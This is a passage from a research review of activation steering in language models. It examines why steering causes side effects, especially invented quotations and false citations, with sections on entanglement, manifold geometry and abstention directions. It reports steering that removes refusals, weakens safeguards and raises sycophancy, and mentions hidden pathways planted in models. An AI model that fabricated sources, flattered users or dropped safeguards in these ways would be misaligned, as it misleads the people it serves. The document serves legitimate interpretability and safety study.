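As a control, Ong and colleagues also steered with random vectors. Even at 7.5 times the normal strength, these vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of a typical side effect. This suggests that side effects depend much more on a vector's direction than on its size.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the disruption explanation, that any large enough push makes a model behave strangely. On Gemma-3-4B, 7.5 times the usual strength is 0.15, which would match the weakest push Tam used if Tam's percentages refer to the activation's whole length. The comparison is rough because Tam used a different model, which may tolerate more or less steering.

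The control was also very small, covering six cells with one random seed, whereas the matrix has thousands of entries. A bigger limitation is that the judge scored behaviours, and a citation can become false without any of those behaviours changing. If a random push left a model citing as often as before but made it name the wrong author a third of the time, its score for citation explicitness would stay the same. The control therefore makes disruption an unlikely reason for a model to cite *more*, but disruption could still make its citations less accurate.

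### Similar vectors can have different side effects

If entanglement came only from steering vectors pointing in partly the same direction, the cosine similarity between two vectors would predict how much steering with one changes the behaviour associated with the other.

Cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly. The raw measure explained between 1% and 19% of the variance, depending on the model, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%.

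One reason is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often aren't. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure reduced thoroughness. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

Entanglement could still be the right explanation, because later layers transform the push before it reaches the text. Two vectors that are perpendicular where the experimenter adds them might affect the same behaviour a few layers later. Ong and colleagues tried to account for this. Using only unsteered text, they estimated how activations at the steering layer turn into activations four or five layers further up. They applied the same transformation to each steering vector, then measured how far the result pointed along a probe's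 direction for the second behaviour:

predicted side effect = (W v) · r

In this formula, v is the steering vector, W is the estimated transformation and r is the probe's direction. Among the strongest tenth of its predictions, this method correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Raw cosine similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time among its own strongest tenth, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

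An experimenter could use this method to predict whether a partisan vector will make a model cite more. A low cosine similarity between that vector and a citing vector would not rule out an increase in citations.

### Accuracy on short-answer tests

The most useful numbers on accuracy come from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*. They used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, aiming to stop the models refusing harmful requests, to reduce hallucination (answers that are made up or contradict a supplied text), or to reduce social bias. They then checked what else had changed, using 18 datasets.

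The measure of side effects is the root mean square of the changes in score. If steering raises one score by 3 points and lowers another by 4, the result is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5 points. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. The table gives the averages across models and methods, in percentage points.

| Area measured | Steered to remove refusal | Steered to reduce hallucination | Steered to reduce bias |
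|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, including sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | (target) | 2.2 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Social behaviours changed the most. Removing refusal made models significantly more sycophantic, defined in this test as bending the truth to reinforce what the user already believes. It also made them try harder to keep the user talking. In the worst case, performance on a social behaviour fell by 76%. One test in this group measures whether the chatbot presents itself as a person, which is fairly close to claiming credentials for itself, but the averages combine its results with those of the other tests.

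Most of the changes in the table were harmful. The main exception was honesty under refusal removal, where about 70% of the squared change was an improvement.

Steering changed reasoning scores by only about one point and hallucination scores by two or three. For several reasons, these small changes may understate how much steering affects what a model knows.

Siu and colleagues kept their interventions mild by discarding any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions too much on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this filter, the side effects of steering refusal or hallucination often more than doubled.

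The format of the tests also hides some kinds of error. On multiple-choice questions, the correct answer was already in the prompt and the model wrote a single token, so it only had to recognise the answer. To cite a book in free text, a model has to recall the title word by word. The model that wrote "Land of the Free" when Tam steered it might well have picked *Land of Hope* from a list. Answers to the open questions were at most 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for a news story with quotations.

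These models had little factual recall to lose. On one of the hallucination tests, which uses questions drawn from Wikipedia, they answered only about 15% correctly even with the settings that did best in validation.

### Hallucination, politics and values

Steering against hallucination also changed the models' political answers. Siu and colleagues asked the models to choose between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Depending on the model and method, the shift ranged from 25% towards the right to 28% towards the left, with Gemma moving left and Llama moving right.

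The researchers measured these shifts indirectly. Llama failed to give a permitted answer about two thirds of the time, so they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two options. A change in those probabilities may not carry over to what the model would write in a full answer.

Even if steering against hallucination changes a model's politics, steering its politics won't necessarily change how much it hallucinates. The opposite-sign pairs in Ong and colleagues' matrix show that side effects don't reliably work in reverse, and neither team steered politics directly.

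In the closest experiment, Siu and colleagues steered models to give more moral answers to short ethical dilemmas. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Tam used, two of the five methods improved the moral answers but also made the model invent more answers to factual questions. However, the same two methods reduced hallucinations that contradict a supplied text.

Researchers can also steer a model towards hallucination on purpose. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. It used the method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts a model's activations under prompts that encourage a trait with those under prompts that discourage it. Hallucination was among the easiest traits to strengthen. Steering raised its score by more than 60 points out of 100 relative to prompting.

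Some of that gap may exist because a prompted model is reluctant to make things up on request. Still, if one vector can make this model hallucinate, a partisan vector might do the same as a side effect. Bas and Novak scored each vector for its own trait, coherence and relevance, but didn't check whether the 49 vectors for other traits also increased hallucination, so their results can't confirm this.

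Their results for public figures suggest another way steering could cause false attribution. When they steered the model towards figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4 for resemblance, compared with 89.1 when they prompted it to play the part. For personality traits, steering did slightly better than prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge that a particular identity requires. If they are right, a partisan vector could make a model sound like a political commentator without improving its recall of what commentators have said, and the model might fill the gaps with plausible inventions.

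This reading fits the Mo Brooks example, but low resemblance scores could also mean that the text had become less coherent, so they aren't strong evidence about knowledge.

### When the knowledge test looks fine but the answers get worse

Goyal and Daumé (2026) show in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that a standard benchmark can miss a serious loss of accuracy. They used five methods to steer four models towards the answer in a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. For instance, a passage might say that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won.

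This raised accuracy on such questions by 8 to 27 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than seven points in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and method. When the models had no passage to read, they answered about as well as before.

Then Goyal and Daumé supplied passages that were on topic but didn't answer the question, such as one about who won the championship in 1996. Accuracy fell in all 20 combinations, by 10 to 25 points. Qwen2.5-7B answered 25% of these questions correctly without steering and between 1% and 8% with it.

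The failure arose partly because the researchers were steering the model to rely more on the passage, which also makes it rely more on a misleading one. A partisan vector wouldn't necessarily have this effect. But the experiment shows that a steered model can keep its score on a knowledge test while getting much worse at using that knowledge when the surrounding text suggests a different answer.

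Something similar could happen in free text, where a model that has just written "says Rep." has to continue with a name and a statement that fit the sentence. None of these experiments tests whether steering makes a model more likely to write something that fits instead of something it remembers correctly.

### Invention before breakdown

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) provide the most direct evidence about invented facts in longer text. They steered 13 models with vectors that changed the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level of the models' summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Summaries are good for spotting inventions because a reader can compare them with the original text.

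Braun and colleagues observed that at high steering strengths, models made up facts that suited the steering, and at still higher strengths they began to repeat words associated with it. The models made up facts more often when steered on sentiment than on reading level. This makes sense because a model can simplify a sentence without changing its facts, but may have to add facts to make a gloomy article sound cheerful.

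As steering gets stronger, some of the text's content seems to become false before the text becomes unreadable. Qwen's false career in Lu and colleagues' experiment also appeared at a strength where the text was still coherent. A check for repetition or broken sentences would miss false attributions in text that is still readable.

The inventions also suited the steered attribute, so they weren't random errors. This favours explanations in which the steering vector, or habits learned in training, shape what the model invents. Steering could still be disrupting recall, because a model that recalls facts poorly might also invent whatever suits the tone. Partisan steering should resemble sentiment steering more than reading-level steering, since an argument needs supporting content.

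However, Braun and colleagues identified the two stages by reading the outputs and didn't report how often each occurred. Their automatic scores compare the wording and meaning of a summary with those of a reference summary. On Llama 8B, those scores held steady under moderate sentiment steering and fell as it became stronger. A lower score might come from an invented fact, a missing point or clumsy phrasing.

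Bas and Novak measured a broader decline in quality. Steering cut average relevance to the question to 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and average coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages probably exaggerate the harm from careful steering, because the experiments included strengths at which both scores were close to zero. Still, a vector that damages text this much might appear to reduce fabrication only because it leaves fewer readable sentences.

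### Does model size matter?

Larger models may be less prone to these problems. Braun and colleagues tested models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones stayed more coherent and more faithful to the source at steering strengths that badly damaged the smaller ones.

Ong and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, with significant side effects in 49% of pairs on Gemma-3-12B and 33% on Gemma-3-4B. But they steered the larger model harder, because its text stayed coherent over a wider range of strengths. If experimenters always steer until just before the text becomes incoherent, a model that tolerates stronger steering could end up with more side effects. Siu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and removing refusal affected social behaviours most at every size.

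The steered models in these five studies had at most 70 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 15 billion. The largest models have memorised more real sources, which should make accurate citation easier, but they can also produce more convincing false ones.

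## Geometric evidence: activations outside the model's normal region

When Braun and colleagues steered models that were writing summaries, false facts appeared before the text broke down. The disruption explanation can account for that order if activations outside the normal region harm accuracy before they harm grammar. Researchers know a good deal about how steering moves activations, but much less about how this affects accuracy.

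### The normal region

A layer of Llama 3.1 8B could in principle produce any list of 4,096 numbers, but on ordinary text it produces only a tiny fraction of them. According to the manifold hypothesis, activations on ordinary text lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Similarly, a city's position in space takes three coordinates to write down, but all cities lie on the Earth's two-dimensional surface. That surface is curved, so a straight line from London to New York runs underground.

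Steering moves activations in a straight line, so it can take them outside the region where the model's activations normally lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" The experimenters moved activations in 50 steps from the average for one day to the average for another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. The model's answer moved through the days in order when they followed a curve fitted to its activations, but jumped between non-adjacent days when they followed a straight line.

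*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure with numbers. A model had inferred that some numbers came from a bell curve centred on 300, and the experimenters pushed its activations in a straight line towards those for a curve centred on 700. On the way, its predictions centred on 500 but were much more spread out than a real bell curve with that centre would be.

Later layers might misread activations outside the normal region because training adjusted their weights only for activations that training text produced. *Curveball Steering* (2026) attributes steered models' loss of ability to this mismatch and proposes steering along curved paths instead. The curve is easy to find for weekdays and numbers because they have an obvious order, but nobody knows what shape a model's representation of party politics has, or how soon steering in a straight line would leave it.

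### A formula for the damage

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned this idea into equations. They assume that when a model handles an input well, its activation very probably lies close to the manifold. They also assume that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold, and that this causes most of the ability a model loses under steering. They call this reliability "validity" and give it a value between 0 and 1. Its average falls with the steering factor m:

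D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the point where the steered activation meets the manifold, L controls how soon validity falls, and p controls how steeply. Positive and negative steering have separate values of all three. If m₀ is 0, L is 4 and p is 1, validity is 0.8 at m = 1, 0.5 at m = 2 and 0.2 at m = 4.

Xu and colleagues use the formula to predict two quantities. One is preference, the log-odds that the model favours an answer showing the target concept over a matched answer showing the opposite. The other is utility, which is meant to capture whether the model can still produce a coherent, relevant answer at all:

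preference = (a · m + b) · D(m) + c

utility = d · D(m) + e

The constant a measures how far the push moves the activation towards the concept, and the other letters are baselines. With a = 1, b = c = 0 and the numbers above, preference is 0.8 at m = 1, 1.0 at m = 2 and 0.8 again at m = 4. Steering strengthens the concept at first, but the effect then weakens as the later layers stop decoding the activation properly. Utility has no such initial rise, because the push doesn't move the activation towards better answers.

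The researchers fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, steered on twelve concepts, including psychopathy and power-seeking. The curves usually explained more than 95% of the variation and never less than 83%.

The curve fits well, but that is weak evidence about the cause. Xu and colleagues chose a flexible curve that peaks and then declines, and they didn't measure how far any activation was from the manifold. Any damage that grows smoothly with steering strength would probably fit the curve about as well.

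Xu and colleagues calculate utility from the total probability that the model gives to two prepared answers, so it falls whenever the model shifts probability to other wording, whether true or false. Utility therefore doesn't measure truth, and the curves can't show whether a model starts misquoting people before, while or after it loses coherence.

### Could a prompt produce the same activation?

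A function is surjective if its outputs cover every point in the target space. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that almost certainly no prompt can produce the activations that steering produces.

Prompts are finite strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can be listed one by one. Each prompt produces a single activation at each position. The activations that prompts can reach are therefore a list of isolated points in a continuous space.

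The squared distance between a steered activation and the activation of any one candidate prompt is a very smooth function of the model's weights. A function of this kind is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first option by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. So for a model that starts from random weights and trains for a finite time, the probability that the two activations match is zero, and it stays zero when added up over the whole list of prompts.

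The proof covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors. It also covers a vector chosen to force a match at one token, because the match almost certainly fails at the next token. It doesn't cover rounding on real computers, although a heavily rounded model behaved the same way in the experiments.

Those experiments used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. An existing algorithm can recover a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeping the one that matches, then doing the same at the next position. It recovered every prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones.

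When Mishra and colleagues made the algorithm accept the nearest token instead, it usually returned the original prompt. In one case, they asked the model how to get ahead quickly in a career and steered it towards an "evil" persona, which recommended sabotage. The algorithm returned the same question word for word, though the unsteered model answered that question with ordinary advice about goals and networking. So the steered activations had left the reachable set without coming close to any other prompt, and this held even when the steering was strong.

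Adding a vector one millionth as long as the activation would almost certainly move the activation outside the reachable set. So would a vector that changed the tone of an answer exactly as intended with no side effects. Mishra and colleagues don't settle how close steered activations are to reachable ones. Since practically every steered run leaves the set, leaving it can't explain why some runs contain invented quotations and others don't. The explanation has to involve something that differs between runs, such as how far the activation moves or in which direction.

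Another result from the same study complicates the use of a prompted-stance control. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of a steered model's answers into the prompt of an unsteered one. With 32 or more, the unsteered model began to behave like the steered one, but its activations moved further from the steered activations. Prompted and steered models can apparently produce similar text from different internal states. If both invented sources at the same rate, that would show that the inventions don't require steering, but their causes could still differ between the two models.

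### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common ways of editing activations, including edits based on a difference of means, take them outside their natural distribution. This happened even when the edited model behaved as the experimenters wanted.

Some departures are harmless. If the next layer's weights W ignore the added vector v, then

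W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the edit changes nothing in that layer's computation, however long v is. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway", a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger. The model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason, or behave differently in a way that nobody is testing for. If disruption causes false attributions, it presumably does so through departures of the pernicious kind.

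*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether the harmful departures from a model's normal region are the larger ones. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an edit pushed the model's internal state beyond its usual range. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she", and the edits were meant to switch the answer. To find out which successful edits had depended on the planted pathways, Liu and Chen turned the pathways off and checked whether the answer flipped back.

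Distance from the nearest natural activation was a poor guide to whether an edit worked through a planted pathway or the model's own mechanism. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never more than 0.62 on either task. A score below 0.5 means that the planted-pathway edits tended to be *closer* to the normal region, so a short steering vector isn't necessarily safe. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a hidden pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

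A different test worked better. Liu and Chen restricted the neurons in later layers to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's margin for that answer disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1 when the planted pathways drove individual neurons out of range.

In models with nothing planted in them, at most 0.8% of the successful standard edits relied on out-of-range neurons, even though some of these edits used vectors up to five times the difference of means. This suggests that the edits usually changed the answer through ordinary activity, which is evidence against the disruption explanation.

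But the test caught at most 2.6% of the cases that depended on a planted pathway when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The tasks were also very simple, such as choosing between "is" and "are", which doesn't require a model to recall facts like what a senator said.

### Direction matters more than distance

Some pushes to an activation have little effect on a model's output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), experimenters gradually moved an activation from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output barely changed until the activation crossed a border, then changed sharply. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that the effect of a small push depends on its direction. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), rotating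 one component of the activation disrupted the output far more than shrinking it did, as one would expect in a model whose layers rescale their input.

The most detailed study of direction is *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), by Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues. They investigated why a steering vector often pushes behaviour the wrong way on some inputs. For each vector, they calculated the matrix of second derivatives of a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin its answer in the desired way. This matrix describes how sharply the loss curves as the vector changes in different directions. Along a few "sharp" directions, a tiny change in the vector produces a large change in behaviour that varies from input to input, while along "flat" directions behaviour hardly changes.

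Azizi and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each. The 15 sharpest directions typically held only 1–5% of a difference-of-means vector's squared length. Steering with only the component in those directions reversed the intended behaviour on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition.

Azizi and colleagues then removed the sharp part and steered with the rest. On Llama 3.1 8B, the sharp part was 2.6% of the squared length in one comparison, so removing it made the vector only about 1% shorter and turned it by about 9 degrees. Yet the gap between the steered and unsteered models' next-token predictions shrank to between a quarter and a third of its former size. They attribute essentially all of the gap to the sharp part, a slight overstatement given what remained. The original and trimmed vectors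 move the activation almost equally far, so distance can't explain the difference.

The cleaned vectors also steered better than the originals in all 25 tests on longer text, and at one layer of Mistral-7B the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. A model's most sensitive directions seem to differ from those along which its activations naturally vary most, since the two sets overlapped about as little as random sets would.

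None of these tests counted invented sources. But if a few per cent of an ordinary steering vector can cause most of the change in a model's predictions, a partisan vector could also have a small component that does most of the harm to accuracy. An experimenter could remove that component, adjust the strength to keep the stance the same and see whether the false attributions go away.

### Moving steered activations back

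If leaving the normal region causes the damage, moving the activation back should repair it. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model for this purpose on a billion activations from a Llama model. It learned to turn noise into realistic activations, much as diffusion-based image generators turn noise into pictures.

The repair method mixes a steered activation with an equal proportion of random noise, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The mixture still contains a trace of the steered concept. The diffusion model fills in the rest with what it learned from natural activations, which pulls the result back towards the normal region.

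Luo and colleagues tested the repair on 500 sparse autoencoder directions in the base version of Llama 8B and on three personality traits in the Instruct version. A language model judged how strongly each answer expressed the steered concept and how fluent it was. In both cases, the repair produced stronger expression of the concept at the same level of fluency. This is better evidence for the manifold hypothesis than a well-fitting curve, because the researchers intervened on the supposed cause and the text improved.

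However, their main comparisons didn't measure factual accuracy. In one example, Luo and colleagues steered a model towards scientific testing methods, and without the repair it got stuck in a loop about "the determination of the method for the determination of the method". With the repair, it recommended following "the National Association of Official Testing Methods". They don't say whether this association exists. If it doesn't, the repair replaced a loop that cited no one with a readable sentence that cites an invented authority, and the new sentence would score higher on fluency with no penalty for the invention.

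A more basic reason not to expect the repair to make text true is that unsteered models invent references too. Their activations are normal by definition, so the normal region includes the activations of a model that is making something up.

The repair may also have little to correct at the strengths Tam used. On a sentiment task with a smaller Llama, it helped most when the added vector was at least as long as the activation, while Tam's vectors were probably 15–30% as long. When Luo and colleagues passed unsteered activations from Llama 8B Instruct through a similar procedure, the model became slightly worse at predicting text. To test whether the repair reduces false attributions, an experimenter would need to compare runs with the same strength of stance and include an unsteered run with the repair switched on.

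### Can this explain the invented quotations?

The simplest form of the disruption explanation predicts that false attributions should become more common as steering gets stronger, that a random vector of the same length should produce about as many as the steering vector, and that these attributions should favour neither political side.

Tam's transcripts can't be used to test the prediction about strength, because Tam printed each prompt at only one strength. The Mo Brooks quotation appeared in fluent text at the weakest setting, which looks like a problem for the explanation, but even that setting probably took the partisan score far outside its natural range.

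The Jonathan Turley byline is harder to explain as disruption, because it appeared when Tam ablated the party direction. That edit was probably very small, and it set the partisan score to zero, which is within its natural range. Zero might still be unusual combined with the rest of that activation, but it's hard to see how such a small change could have damaged the model's recall.

Tam reports no runs with random vectors. Random vectors barely changed the behaviours that Ong and colleagues scored, but none of those scores depends on whether a source is real. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in random directions weakened other safeguards in some models, so even a vector with no particular meaning can be harmful.

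The political pattern fits the explanation poorly, because general damage wouldn't be expected to produce sources that suit the steered side. But the sources matched that side only imperfectly, and ordinary next-token prediction could explain the pattern once steering had produced a partisan opening.

General damage should also affect prompts unrelated to politics. Tam steered the model at 0.15 on two such questions, about which car to buy and the best energy source for a home, and describes both as unaffected. The energy answers were almost the same in both directions, listing electricity, natural gas and solar power. These results are only weak evidence against general damage, because a generic list has no names or quotations to get wrong.

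The car question is a better test. Under leftward steering, the model wrote that the Honda CR-V was the "2024 AutoGuide.com Car of the Year". Tam calls the prompt unaffected, presumably because neither car answer leans left or right, but the model attributed an award to a named website, and that can be checked. If the award is invented, the model produced a false attribution with no political side, as the disruption explanation predicts. Telling whether steering caused it would require an unsteered run.

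A more modest version of the disruption explanation is also possible. In this version, the steering vector supplies the stance, the text so far determines what kind of person the model quotes, and disruption explains only why the quotation is false. Every word in a sentence helps the model keep the grammar right, but an exact quotation or subtitle may depend on recalling one particular item. A small change to the activations could therefore spoil the recall without breaking the grammar. It could also weaken whatever normally makes the model hold back when it doesn't know something.

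This is speculative, but it fits some of the geometric evidence. Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that small departures can matter more than large ones. And if activations have stable regions with sharp borders, the activation for a partly memorized title might lie close to a border, where a slight push would turn *Land of Hope* into "Land of the Free".

If the modest version is right, adding a random vector of the same length would make a larger share of the model's citations false, even if the model cited no more often. None of the steering studies described so far measured that share.

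The geometric explanation also requires that moving activations out of the normal region weakens the model's recall or caution in most directions. If only a few directions have this effect, and the partisan vector points partly along one of them, then the cause is entanglement rather than distance from the normal region. The vector would be changing a specific feature, such as one that represents how familiar a name is.

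## Edits to single directions: familiarity, confidence and unintended content

A partisan vector could make a model invent sources by changing a feature unrelated to politics. The most likely candidates are features that affect whether the model answers or admits ignorance (abstention), and features that affect how certain it sounds. Researchers have found directions for both in several models and edited them one at a time. Their results give a rough idea of which features a partisan vector would have to change, and by how much, to cause false attributions.

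### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for sparse autoencoder latents that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They had Gemma 2 2B complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then compared how often each latent was active on the last token of known and unknown names.

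Some latents were active almost exclusively on either known or unknown entities across all four categories. The best latent for known entities responds to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the best one for unknown entities responds to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model along these latents and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-entity latent made it decline to answer nearly every time. Raising the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up athlete it had declined to discuss without steering.

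If steering towards a party also raised the known-entity latent or lowered the unknown-entity one, the model might describe a nonexistent study when it would otherwise have held back. But the vectors in this experiment were about twice as long as the activations, while the strongest steering vector in Tam's partisan experiments was probably 0.3 times the length of the activations. A small familiarity component in a partisan vector would therefore be a far weaker edit.

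### The same latents at ordinary values

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether these latents still matter at values they take on ordinary text. They first repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. (The keyword search from the original study would have put the second figure at 92% for the same answers.)

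Next they set the unknown-entity latent at the last token of the name to either about 15.5, which is already high for ordinary text, or about 118, the value it reaches under the published steering. Without editing, the latent never went above 32 on the test questions. On 400 new questions, the model abstained 37% of the time without an edit and 49% with the latent at 118. With the latent at 15.5, it abstained 38.5% of the time, and that 1.5-point increase could easily be due to chance.

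So the latent clearly affects abstention only when it is far outside its natural range. Even the extreme value raised abstention by 12 points, compared with 46 for the published steering. The published method also edits the tokens between the name and the end of the prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Che and Li separately tested the known-entity latent on entities with a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also known as BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, the model was 11.2 points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying the whole activation at one token from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered nearly all of that difference, raising accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value recovered none of it, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

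### Installation, removal and rescue

Familiarity could still affect the model's behavior even if these two latents capture it badly. Che and Li therefore tested a difference-of-means direction between known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Tam steered. They paired each question about a known name with a similar question about an unknown one and swapped the two questions' natural values along this direction.

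Installation copies the direction's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question. If the direction is enough to cause abstention, the model should start abstaining. Removal copies the value the other way, and the model should stop abstaining if abstention depends on the direction. Rescue starts with an edit to an earlier layer that reduces abstention on unknown names, then restores the direction's original value at a later layer while keeping the first edit in place. If the first edit reduced abstention by changing this direction's value, the model should abstain again.

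The table gives the number of questions on which each model abstained.

| Run | Gemma 2 2B (148 pairs) | Llama 3.1 8B (400 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Known names, no edit | 45 | 120 |
| Known names, installation | 56 | 280 |
| Unknown names, no edit | 86 | 299 |
| Unknown names, removal | 61 | 287 |
| Unknown names, earlier layer edited | 64 | 249 |
| Unknown names, earlier layer edited and direction restored | 66 | 262 |

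Llama abstained on 179 more unknown names than known ones. Installation produced 160 extra abstentions, or 89% of that gap, but removal eliminated only 12, or 7%. Rescue restored 13 of the 50 abstentions lost to the earlier edit, or 26%. In Gemma, removal had the larger effect, at 61% of the gap compared with 27% for installation, but rescue restored only 9% of the lost abstentions.

The two latents did worse than the direction. In Gemma, the unknown-entity latent scored 12% for installation and 7% for removal, and the known-entity latent scored 5% and 20%. All four results are compatible with no effect. The method can detect features that a model relies on, since a set of 147 latents for subject–verb agreement in a much smaller model scored about 95% on both tests.

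Removal matters most for false attribution because it shows whether making an unfamiliar name look familiar stops the model from abstaining. It often did in Gemma, but it made a difference of only 3 percentage points in Llama. This suggests that if Tam's vector had made an invented study look as familiar as a real one, Llama would still have abstained nearly as often.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that. First, Che and Li edited one token at one layer, and other parts of the network may have compensated for the missing signal. Second, a steering vector usually acts on many tokens and can push a feature past its natural range, where the published steering had large effects.

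### Other directions that control abstention

Factors other than familiarity also affect abstention. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied three reasons for declining to answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. They built pairs of questions that differ in one slot. For missing knowledge, a pair might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a made-up novel. They used 64 pairs to compute a difference-of-means vector for each reason.

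In Qwen3-4B, subtracting each vector at some middle layers reduced abstention, while random vectors had no effect. The vectors also affected one another's targets, which suggests that they share a component. A steering vector might therefore reduce abstention by weakening refusal in general, even if it contains nothing about familiarity. This effect may be small, since removing refusal changed hallucination scores only slightly in Siu and colleagues' tests.

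Itai and colleagues also made vectors the usual way, from separate, unmatched sets of questions, and these had consistently weaker effects on abstention. Tam's party direction also comes from unmatched examples.

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, found a direction for confabulation, which they define as making up facts about unknown entities. They asked Llama 3 8B about the early signs of Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder, a disease that doesn't exist. Without steering, the model listed headaches, facial pain and numbness. Steering it towards confabulation only replaced these invented symptoms with others, a gradual loss of motor function and changes in body shape. When they steered it away from confabulation, the model replied that there was no such disorder.

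A vector made from questions about celebrities also reduced invention in other categories, including law, medicine and airports. At moderate strengths, the model answered questions about real entities about as well as before. As steering in the opposite direction grew stronger, invention increased and then declined, possibly because the text had become too noisy. A partisan vector with a component along the celebrity vector's direction could therefore make invention more or less common, depending on the component's sign and size.

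Editing many latents at once can also make a model invent things. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tried to make a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model better at judging when to refuse. Steering with the single best familiarity latent didn't help. Ablating 200 latents together had a much larger effect than ablating 200 random ones. It raised wrong answers on known entities from 62% to 77% and lowered correct ones from 8% to 0%, though it had looked like a success before a language model checked the answers. Roughly half of the new wrong answers replaced correct ones, and the rest presumably replaced refusals.

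The random control worked properly in that experiment and showed that the chosen latents mattered. Only checking the answers could show whether the change was an improvement.

### Detecting an invention and preventing it

A model's activations may show that a name is invented even when the model writes about it as if it were real. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe could perfectly separate invented entities from real ones, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time.

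The researchers compared a direction that detects invented entities with one that makes the model refuse, and found them about 83 degrees apart (cosine 0.12). They also built a detector from the difference between activations on invented and real entities. Adding this vector pushed activations towards the values for invented entities, but the model refused *less* often and fabricated more. The researchers suspect the vector had captured differences in prompt structure.

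This makes it harder to test for entanglement by inspecting vectors. In Gemma, a partisan vector that moves activations towards the values for real entities could reduce invention, rather than increase it as one might expect. Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models that ranged from fabricating most answers about invented entities to refusing all such questions. They conclude that the angle can't be used to predict how well steering will work.

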